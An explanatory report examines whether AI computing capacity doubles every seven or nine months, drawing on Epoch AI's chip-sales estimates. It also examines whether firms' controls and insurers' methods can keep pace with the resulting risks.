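# How fast AI computing capacity is doubling, and whether firms and insurers can manage the risks at that pace

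## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

AI computing capacity is the processing power of the specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. It has grown several-fold since 2022, as technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and the data centres that house them. Over the same period, ordinary businesses have taken up AI to deal with customers, process insurance claims and defend their networks. A failure in any of these uses can cost somebody money, as can a fire in a data centre. Firms try to limit these losses with internal controls, and they pay insurers to cover part of the rest.

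These two developments led to the claim that the world's AI computing capacity, or the amount added to it each quarter, doubles every seven to nine months, and that organisations cannot manage the resulting risks at that speed.

The first part of the claim, that computing capacity is doubling at a certain pace, is a measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, put the doubling time at seven months in January 2026, and Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that October, put it at nine months. The second part compares how fast risk grows with how fast firms' controls and insurers' methods improve. A doubling time for chips doesn't measure either speed, so anyone defending the second part has to show that risk rises with computing capacity, estimate roughly how fast, and measure the controls as well.

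### Who makes the claim

The full claim has no identifiable original source. It appears to combine growth figures from Epoch AI with warnings that insurers, brokers and consultants published separately, mostly in 2026.

*AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months* comes closest to stating both parts of the claim together. The article, by a small Michigan technology vendor called Tech Jack Solutions, is based on Epoch AI's June 2026 database update. It argues that capacity is growing "faster than enterprise planning cycles can track" and urges firms to revise their compliance and investment plans more often. It is a weak source because it covers planning and regulation but makes no argument about insurance, and because it misdescribes the data. It warns that the seven-month figure covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU clusters, but that caveat applies to a different Epoch AI database.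 Epoch AI fitted the seven-month trend to its estimates of chip sales across the major designers.

The better-known warnings are about how quickly firms adopt AI. Willis, an insurance broker, said in May 2026 that "the rate of adoption is outpacing existing AI governance frameworks", according to Captive International's *Willis warns on rapid uptake of AI* (2026). Governance here means the rules and oversight that determine who in a firm may use AI, what they may use it for, and who is responsible for the results. Allianz Commercial (2026), which insures companies, had said in January that many firms adopt AI before their oversight, the law and their staff's skills are ready for it. In August Rhodri Arrowsmith, a managing partner at IBM Consulting, wrote in TechRadar's *AI is scaling faster than organizations can control* that deployment "often progresses faster than governance frameworks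 can evolve".

Other warnings concern the buildings and machines, and so relate more closely to the growth in computing capacity. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, warned in June 2026 that the data-centre boom was outpacing insurers' innovation. Intelligent Insurer's *Data centre boom outpacing insurer innovation warns AM Best* (2026) describes gaps in coverage that are already emerging. By November, Rosanes (2026) was reporting in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured. This problem is separate from the one Willis raises. A bank that lets staff use a chatbot without supervision has a governance problem whether or not the data centre can be insured, and fixing that problem would not make a $10 billion campus easier to insure.

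Risk managers' associations have made a broader argument, in which AI is at most one cause among several. Airmic, the British association of corporate risk managers, uses the heading "Risk is outpacing insurance" to refer to risk in general. The Institute of Risk Management's *Risk Trends 2026* calls annual reviews and static risk registers "increasingly out of date" because of the speed of disruption. Neither statement is based on a doubling time for AI chips.

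Most of these organisations sell something a worried firm would buy. Willis arranges insurance and advises on risk, Allianz Commercial writes policies, and IBM Consulting helps companies organise their use of AI. Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), has called for coordinated action to close what it sees as a protection gap in AI, meaning the losses that insurance doesn't cover. According to The Royal Gazette, its advice to firms includes pairing traditional coverage with dedicated AI products.

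Such interests are a reason to ask for evidence, though they do not all push towards alarm. A company that sells insurance has a motive to call a risk both serious and manageable. Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, expects AI data centres to generate about $91 billion in cumulative premiums by 2030, and it considers even the largest commercial risks "fundamentally insurable through private-market solutions" (*Time to build*, 2026).

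### Compute, chips and the H100-equivalent

In the field, "compute" means processing power. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI chip is a processor built to carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the examples of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium series and Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips.

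The chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, often over weeks, until the model performs well. In inference, the trained model answers requests or carries out tasks. Most of the losses that worry a firm using AI arise at inference, such as when a customer receives a wrong answer or a software agent deletes the wrong file. Many chips can do either job, so a figure for total capacity does not measure how much of it is serving users.

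Since chips differ greatly in power, counting them tells us little. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out, has two steps:

1. Divide the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (Eight bits is the length of the numbers in the calculation; short numbers make for faster arithmetic, and AI work tolerates them.)
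2. Multiply the ratio by the number of chips.

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips each count for less than one H100. Nvidia sold roughly 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, which Epoch AI counts as about 47,000 H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents measure chips' peak performance according to their specifications. Real performance can fall short, and a chip stored in a warehouse until it can be connected to power counts the same as an identical chip in use.

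### The tank and the tap

"AI computing capacity" can refer to two quantities, and published statements often don't distinguish them. Installed capacity, a stock, is the total processing power of all AI chips in existence at a given date. Capacity additions, a flow, are the processing power of the chips sold in a period, usually a quarter.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and this stock had tripled in twelve months. That implies a stock of a little under 7 million at the start of the year and additions of about 13 million during it, an estimated 2.7 times the additions in 2024. Computing capacity therefore grew by a factor of 3 in 2025 when measured by the stock, and by a factor of 2.7 when measured by the flow of annual additions.

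The two factors would be equal if additions had always grown at one constant rate. They differ when that rate changes, because a slowdown in additions takes time to show in the stock. If chipmakers had sold exactly as much in 2026 as in 2025, additions would have stopped growing and had no doubling time, but the stock would still have risen from 20 million to about 33 million.

Chips also go into service some time after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it is six months. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because it considers their number small compared with recent sales.

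The seven-month and nine-month estimates are both doubling times for the rate at which new computing capacity is added. Epoch AI presented the earlier estimate as growth in total available computing capacity, but obtained it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales.

### Doubling time

A doubling time is the number of months that a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at a constant rate. Let *g* be the factor by which the quantity grows in a year, so that *g* = 3 means a tripling. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2, solving for *t* and converting years to months gives

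doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For the January 2026 estimate, *g* = 3.3, whose logarithm is 1.194, and the formula gives 7.0 months. For the October estimate, which Epoch AI states as growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, the logarithm is 0.916 and the answer is 9.1 months.

A two-month difference in doubling time compounds. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies a quantity by about 36, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by a little under 16.

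The formula works on any growth factor, so it is easy to mix up doubling times for different things. For 2025, it gives 7.6 months for the stock and 8.4 months for the additions. The same round numbers also appear in measurements of individual facilities, which are not figures for the world's capacity. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a doubling time of nine months for the performance of leading AI supercomputers, and Epoch AI reports one of seven months for the record held by the largest single data centre.

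### How firms and insurers manage risk

A retailer that uses an AI model to answer customers can manage the risk in four steps. First, it identifies what could go wrong, such as the model promising refunds that the retailer does not owe or disclosing someone's address. Second, it puts controls in place, such as a cap on the refunds the model may grant and a human check on unusual cases. Third, it transfers some of the remaining risk by buying insurance or signing a contract that makes the model's supplier liable for certain losses. Suppliers usually try to cap that liability, which is why Gallagher Re tells firms to read the contracts. Fourth, it monitors the risk by keeping a log of incidents and revisiting the earlier steps when the model or its use changes. The Institute of Risk Management's complaint about annual reviews concerns this last step, since a supplier can replace a model several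 times between reviews.

An insurer starts from exposure, the amount of activity or value that could suffer or cause a loss. For the retailer's model, exposure might be the number of conversations it handles. For a data centre, it might be the cost of rebuilding plus the income lost during that time. Exposure is only one part of risk. If a model handles twice as many conversations with half the error rate, the expected number of errors does not change.

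The insurer then selects which customers to accept. Some insurers now examine an applicant's AI systems and governance before granting cover, a process that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, likens to a technical audit. The price must cover the expected loss (the chance of a claim times its likely size), expenses, and a margin for error. Next, the insurer limits its possible payout by capping the whole policy, setting lower caps for particular kinds of loss, and excluding some losses entirely. A policy that neither names nor excludes AI losses may still cover them, even though its price didn't account for them. The industry calls this silent AI cover. Finally, the insurer reinsures, paying another company to take a share of its largest losses.

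*The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece in Insurance Journal, points out in discussing cyber risk that insurance works best when losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the bill will nearly always fall between $4 million and $16 million, which the insurer can plan for. Now suppose that all 1,000 firms rely on one AI model and lose money only when that model fails. The expected bill is still $10 million a year, but on average the insurer will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the remaining year. A premium that covers the average bill would leave the insurer bankrupt in that year unless it held a great deal of capital or reinsurance.

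Accumulation risk is the chance that one event causes losses under many policies at once. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that Gallagher Re sees this risk in AI because many firms in different industries and countries use the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them. Insurers limit how much hurricane losses accumulate by spreading policies across regions, but this does not help if every policyholder has the same AI supplier.

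The risk-management gap is the risk an organisation carries minus the risk its controls and insurance can handle. This gap can widen even when controls keep pace with risk. If a firm faces potential AI losses of $100 million and can handle $90 million, its gap is $10 million. If both figures double within a year, the gap doubles to $20 million, but the firm can still handle 90 percent of the risk. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence for the second half of the claim. A fall in the share of the risk that the firm can handle would be better evidence.

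## How is the world's AI computing capacity estimated?

No register of AI chips exists, and the companies that design them rarely disclose how many they sell. Epoch AI therefore estimates sales from the companies' published revenue and from chip costs reported by journalists and analysts. It released these estimates as its AI Chip Sales dataset on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Errors in the dataset can affect both the seven-month and the nine-month doubling times.

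The dataset covers the main data-centre chips from six designers. At the start of 2026, Nvidia's chips made up over 60 percent of the total computing power, and Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest. AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon had small shares. Coverage begins in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other four.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI goes through five steps:

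1. Find the revenue from AI chips. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates "compute" from networking, meaning the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The researchers assume that hardware brought in 95 to 99 percent of it, and software and cloud services the rest.
2. Split that revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give clues when they present quarterly results. Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100's, earned $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue, and nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the next quarter.
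3. Divide each model's revenue by its price. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so the researchers set a range from press reports, analysts' estimates and executives' remarks. For 2025 they use $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100.
4. Multiply the number of chips by each chip's power in H100-equivalents.
5. Convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end a month later than calendar quarters, into calendar quarters.

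Since the revenue shares and prices are uncertain, the researchers enter them as ranges. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the middle result, and the published range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results.

In a table published in late January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 541,067 B300 chips, an upgraded version of Blackwell, were sold in the third quarter of 2025, with a range of 460,762 to 637,915. At the table's typical price of $43,000, those chips cost about $23.3 billion. The assumed price ranges from about $38,000 to $49,000, so the same $23.3 billion would have bought about 612,000 chips at the low end and about 475,000 at the high end. Uncertainty about the price therefore accounts for most of the published range, which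 is slightly wider because the B300's share of revenue is uncertain too.

The next step is to convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. The dataset lists a B300 at about 5,000 trillion, or 2.53 times as many. The 541,067 B300s therefore count as about 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.16 million to 1.61 million. Both ends of that range use the same factor of 2.53, so the range reflects uncertainty about the number of chips but not about the conversion. The table leaves its figures unrounded because this makes totals slightly more accurate, but Epoch AI warns readers not to treat them as precise.

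### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

An estimate can be badly wrong about how much computing capacity exists and still be right about how fast it grows, provided it is always off by the same proportion. Suppose the estimate is 20 percent too low in every quarter, perhaps because the assumed prices are too high. To get the growth over a year, we divide the later estimate by the earlier one. Both are 0.8 times the true capacity, so the 0.8 cancels and the doubling time is correct.

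The estimated doubling time is wrong only if *k*, the ratio of the estimate to the true value, changes over time. If *k* rises by a factor *r* each year, the estimated annual growth factor is *r* times the true one. For example, if a series misses 10 percent of sales at its start and none two years later, *k* rises from 0.9 to 1 and *r* is about 1.05. True growth of 3 times a year would then appear as 3.16 times, and a doubling time of 7.6 months would appear as 7.2 months.

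The dataset contains no AMD, Amazon or Huawei chips from before 2024. Epoch AI puts these companies' share of production at under 10 percent in early 2024 and believes it was smaller before that. Leaving them out makes the earliest totals slightly too low and slightly overstates growth since 2022, but it doesn't affect a trend that starts in 2024.

### How well the method works for Nvidia and AMD

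Nvidia has made one disclosure that allows a direct check of the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence for Epoch AI's price assumptions than an independent test would be, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's figure to set them. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found a bug that had made the program use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Correcting it pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

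Blackwell is a better test, and the estimate for it was about 15 percent too low. Adding the missing 460,000 chips would raise the total by almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and removing the excess Hoppers would lower it by 0.3 million, so on Huang's figures the estimated total was about 0.9 million too low. The shortfall would be smaller if many of the missing chips were B100s, a weaker Blackwell model that the dataset does not list separately. The growth estimate was also too low, because Blackwell is the newer generation and the undercount falls in the later quarters.

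The estimate of the world total depends more on the price of a Blackwell chip than on any other single assumption. Epoch AI estimates that these chips provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, so a 10 percent error in their price would shift the total by about 4 percent. The price is also hard to determine, because Nvidia sells most of the chips in racks of 72 together with other processors and networking equipment. Analysts' estimates of a rack's price imply $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, and Nvidia records some of that money as networking revenue. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in volume.

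Two simplifications push the Nvidia estimate up. The researchers divide compute revenue by chip prices to estimate the number of chips, but some of that revenue comes from other server parts, and some came from the L40, a cheaper processor whose sales they round down to zero. Including this revenue yields too many chips, though they set their price ranges a little higher to allow for the server parts. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, when Hopper sales were still small, so the L40 error probably raises the early estimate more than the later one and makes growth look slightly too slow.

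AMD's chips go through the same steps, but the revenue data is less detailed. AMD reports one figure for its whole data-centre division, which also sells ordinary server processors. The company disclosed that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, and more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For other quarters, the researchers estimate the AI share of the division's revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, they estimate it was between 35 and 50 percent of $4.34 billion. Errors in these estimates could distort AMD's quarterly growth, but AMD is too small for them to change the world total much.

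### Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Google's TPUs had no market price in the years the original dataset covers, because Google only used them itself and rented them to cloud customers. It buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and related networking equipment, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Broadcom's executives said that custom processors brought in 65 to 70 percent of that revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer for these processors, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

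To convert this spending into a number of chips, the researchers estimate what a TPU costs to make by adding up its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then add Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 percent of the selling price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. They consider anything from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. A given sum would buy 43 percent more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

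A wrong margin that applied equally to every TPU would change the estimated level of computing capacity but not its growth rate. An error in the price of one model can affect both. The researchers estimate that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, and two outside estimates are close to that, but one semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. If that firm is right, Google got 50 percent more TPUv7s for its money than the dataset shows. Because the TPUv7 only entered production in the second half of 2025, the estimates of both recent capacity and the growth rate would be too low.

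These errors matter more as Google's TPU volumes rise. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The computing power of its shipments had doubled in one quarter.

The dataset's largest known mistake was its estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip. The researchers at first had no sales figure, so they used satellite images and company statements, which suggested that two large campuses serving the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million of the chips. They guessed that this was about half of the total, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gave an estimate of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

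The true figure was thus well outside the plausible range. In a note in the January table, the researchers had also written that they were "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. A Trainium2 counts as about 0.67 of an H100, so the excess 1.1 million chips had added about 740,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 5 percent of the world total that Epoch AI had published that month. Because the researchers had overestimated both years, their figure for growth in additions from 2024 to 2025 was only about 2 percent too high.

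Amazon's rows in that table had no ranges. A missing range means that the researchers have no probabilistic model for the figure, and Epoch AI cautions against reading it as a sign of certainty. When there is a range, it covers only the uncertainties the researchers modeled. The Trainium2 error came from a guess about how much of Amazon's stock of those chips was in two places, so more precise satellite images would not have corrected it.

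The quarterly split of Amazon's chips is also rough. For the revised total, the researchers assume steady growth of 11 to 22 percent a quarter, based on an analyst firm's chart of production. They also leave out Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, because they lacked figures for it when they wrote the method. This omission made estimated capacity slightly too low at the end of 2025, and it would lower the estimated growth rate if it continued as Trainium3 sales rose.

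Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among other analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. For 2025, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department gave a total of only 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI followed SemiAnalysis, whose work was the most detailed, and chose 200,000 for the 910B and 600,000 for the 910C.

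Their table divides these annual totals into four equal quarters, so it doesn't show how Huawei's sales grew within a year. The 910C, for example, appears with 150,000 chips and a range of 125,000 to 175,000 in every quarter of 2025. In a note, they call the ranges "relatively unprincipled" and caution against taking them too literally. Errors in Huawei's figures have a limited effect on the world total, because its chips came to about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, or some 4 percent of the world's additions. Even halving that figure would lower the total additions for the year by only about 2 percent.

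Cambricon is the only designer whose annual report gives a chip count. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025 across all product lines. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centres, a number it infers from their revenue, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Published specifications for the Siyuan 590 vary. The researchers count each one as 0.26 of an H100, so Cambricon's 2025 sales equal fewer than 29,000 H100s.

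The dataset leaves out other chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI believes that all the missing chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of these companies as limited. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives figures for eight Chinese designers missing from the dataset, and these add up to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the world total. The omissions make the estimate of total capacity too low, but they affect the estimated growth rate only if the missing companies' capacity is growing faster or slower than the rest.

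### Precision, memory and networking

The H100-equivalent is one possible unit, and others would give different totals. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for inference, and major AI companies use it for training. Comparing chips on 16-bit arithmetic would usually make little difference. Most chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the ratio between two chips' speeds is about the same in both cases. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

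Blackwell chips are harder to convert into H100-equivalents because they can also compute with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. At 8 bits, a B200 and a B300 both count as 2.53 H100s. In its study of performance per dollar, Epoch AI instead multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Its results imply that a B300 is worth about 1.5 B200s. The 541,067 B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025 would then count as roughly 2 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.37 million.

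The choice of numerical precision can also change the answer to a policy question. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The result depended on whether IFP rated Blackwell chips on 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The more developers move their work to 4 bits, the more the 8-bit unit undervalues the newest chips and understates both total computing capacity and its growth rate.

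The unit also leaves out memory. To answer a request, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's internal numbers from its memory, and the speed of this fetching, called memory bandwidth, often limits inference more than arithmetic does. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100 but 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The dataset counts the two as equal. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules and sold in China, counts as only 15 percent of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at inference because of its high bandwidth.

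Epoch AI defends the simpler unit by arguing that an AI chip's basic purpose is to perform operations, and that people can picture a number of H100s more easily than a number of operations. A single figure that included memory would require weighting it against operations, and the right weighting depends on the work, because training a model requires a different balance of arithmetic and bandwidth than serving a chatbot.

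The omission makes growth in inference capacity look too slow. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than 8-bit operations. In November 2026 the group introduced an index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent undervalues chips with a lot of bandwidth and overvalues those with little, so it can make estimates of total capacity too high or too low, depending on the mix of chips.

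Networking is left out for a similar reason, and partly because Nvidia and Broadcom report networking revenue separately, which lets the researchers exclude it when they count chips. But large models run on many chips at once, and slow connections leave some of them idle. Nvidia's A800 and H800, which it made for China before the H20, had slower connections than the A100 and H100 but nearly the same arithmetic speed, and the dataset counts them the same. The effect on estimated total capacity is small because Nvidia sold few of them. If connections improve with each generation, leaving them out also makes growth in useful capacity look too slow.

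### Chips sold and chips running

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI points out that the server then has to reach its final owner, and that installation can take further weeks or months. Chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold don't count.

Because of this delay between sale and use, the dataset's total overstates running capacity. The doubling time is still accurate if the delay stays the same length, but if the delay grows, running capacity doubles more slowly than sales data indicate. Suppose the stock of chips sold tripled in a year while the delay rose from three months to six, perhaps because new data centres were waiting for power. Running capacity would then grow by a factor of only 2.3, and its doubling time that year would be about ten months instead of 7.6.

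Converting Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters matters less. Epoch AI assumes that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter, although they usually rise. When sales grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, this makes the estimate for each calendar quarter about 0.6 percent too high. That percentage is the same every quarter, so it doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. The error is larger when a new generation of chips arrives suddenly, because the method spreads part of the jump in sales into the previous calendar quarter.

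The last quarter in the table is a more serious source of error. When Epoch AI published the January version, Nvidia's accounts ran only to 26 October 2025, so the fourth quarter contained less than a month of sales. It shows 180,066 B300s, a third of the previous quarter's number. The table marks such rows as incomplete, but including them in a trend would show a collapse in sales that never happened. The same cut-off helps explain why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents, while later estimates for the end of 2025 came to 20 million.

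Finally, the estimate of installed capacity is too high because it includes chips that have worn out or become too inefficient to be worth their electricity, though the error is small so far. The table's chips from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so if their owners had scrapped them all by the end of 2025, the stock of 20 million would have been 8 percent smaller. Most are probably still in use, since earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*.

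Retirements do not affect capacity additions, because a chip scrapped in 2026 was still sold in 2022. Their effect on the stock depends on how fast the stock is growing. If every chip lasts four years and sales have long tripled every year, retired chips make up about 1 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If sales have instead grown 50 percent a year, the share is about 20 percent. While growth is steady, the share stays constant and the doubling time is correct. In a slowdown, the share would rise, and the dataset would show the stock growing faster than it was.

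## Is capacity doubling every seven months or every nine?

Both figures measure growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, but over different periods. The seven-month figure averages growth from 2022 to 2025, which includes an exceptional surge in 2023. The nine-month figure starts in 2024, after the surge. The range "seven to nine months" therefore combines two separate measurements and is not a margin of error around a single one.

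### The January estimate

Epoch AI published the first estimate on 9 January 2026 under the headline "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months". It estimated that total available computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That interval corresponds to doubling times of six to eight months.

"Total available computing capacity" describes a stock, but the calculation used a flow. Epoch AI took the number of H100-equivalents sold in each quarter and fitted a log-linear regression to it, a standard way of estimating a constant growth rate. If sales grow by the same percentage every quarter, their logarithm rises by the same amount every quarter, so a plot of the logarithm against time is a straight line. Real sales scatter around such a line. The regression finds the line

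ln(sales in quarter *q*) = *a* + *b* × *q*

that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data as small as possible. The slope *b* is the rise in the logarithm per quarter, and the growth factor for a year is e to the power 4*b*. For growth of 3.3 times a year, *b* is about 0.30, which means that sales rise by about 35 percent a quarter.

The confidence interval for the slope is wider when the quarterly figures lie further from the line and when there are fewer of them. With 15 quarters of data, a 90 percent interval extends about 1.8 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the method's assumptions hold, nine out of ten intervals calculated this way contain the true growth rate.

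Two of those assumptions don't fit the years 2022 to 2025 well. One is that sales grew at a constant rate throughout, and the other is that a quarter above the line makes the next quarter no more likely to be above it. The interval also treats the sales figures as exact, although Epoch AI says most of its ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two.

Other publications have cited the January figure as the growth rate of the stock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from a Stanford University institute, states that global capacity grew 3.3-fold a year and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Readers would naturally assume that the 17.1 million total had grown 3.3-fold a year, but the regression did not measure growth in that total.

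Fitting the line to the stock would have produced an artificially higher growth rate. Epoch AI's table contains no chips sold before 2022, so its running total starts from zero and grows very fast at first. Between the end of 2022 and the end of September 2025, it rises from 0.28 million to 16.5 million H100-equivalents, or 4.4-fold a year. Quarterly sales don't have this problem, so they were the better choice for a regression, and the mistake was in the wording.

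### The October estimate

On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate, this time explicitly for the chips sold each quarter. Their computing power had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly 6-fold. Epoch AI links that surge to the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, after which companies rushed to buy chips for training and inference, mostly Nvidia's new H100.

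The January table already shows this break once its rows are added up, though the sums here are not Epoch AI's. Sales rose from 0.09 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million in the fourth quarter of 2023, a 5.9-fold increase in one year. They then rose from 0.92 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, a 4.2-fold increase in 18 months. That is about 2.6-fold a year, close to the October figure.

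Before the surge, sales had hardly grown. Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 and 77,000 in the fourth. Growth was slow in 2022, jumped in 2023, and has since been somewhere between the two, so it did not fade steadily from a high starting point.

Most of the surge came from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives Nvidia's compute revenue as $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year (3.4 times as much) and $102.3 billion the year after that (2.6 times as much). Buyers in 2023 were also switching from the A100 to the H100, which delivers about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar at the table's typical prices, but such a switch raises growth only while it is under way.

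An older estimate also suggests that 2023 was the exception. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling about every ten months. The comparison is loose because that estimate covers one company and measures accumulated computing power. But its period includes the 2023 surge, so growth in the other years must have averaged less than 2.3-fold.

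The gap between seven and nine months comes more from the choice of starting date than from anything that happened in 2026. Fitting the same kind of regression to the January table from 2024 onward gives growth of 2.7-fold a year, or a doubling time of 8.3 months. The change of starting date therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the drop in annual growth from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, measured in logarithms. The rest reflects sales after September 2025 and revisions to earlier figures.

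### How solid is the January slope?

Some chipmakers enter the table only in 2024, and the 2023 surge falls in the middle of the fitted period. Either could distort the January estimate.

AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI considers their effect on growth "likely minimal" because it puts their share of production at less than 10 percent. The three companies did supply only 9 percent of all the computing power sold from the start of 2022 through that quarter. But the regression was fitted to quarterly sales, and they supplied 25 percent of the computing power sold in that quarter alone (22 percent if we scale the Trainium2 figures down to match Amazon's later disclosure). Including them raises the increase in sales from the previous quarter from 30 percent to 73 percent.

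How much of that jump was real depends on what the three companies had sold before. If they sold nothing before 2024, all of it was real. If they had always supplied a quarter of the market, the jump from their arrival is an artefact of the table. Refitting the regression with different sets of makers shows how much this matters:

| Makers | Quarters | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
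|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.3 (3.0 to 3.6) | 7.0 months |
| Nvidia and Google | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.5 (3.3 to 3.8) | 6.6 months |
| All makers in the table | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9 (3.6 to 4.2) | 6.1 months |
| All makers in the table | Q1 2022 to unfinished Q4 2025 | 3.4 (2.9 to 4.0) | 6.8 months |
| All makers in the table | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7 (2.5 to 3.0) | 8.3 months |

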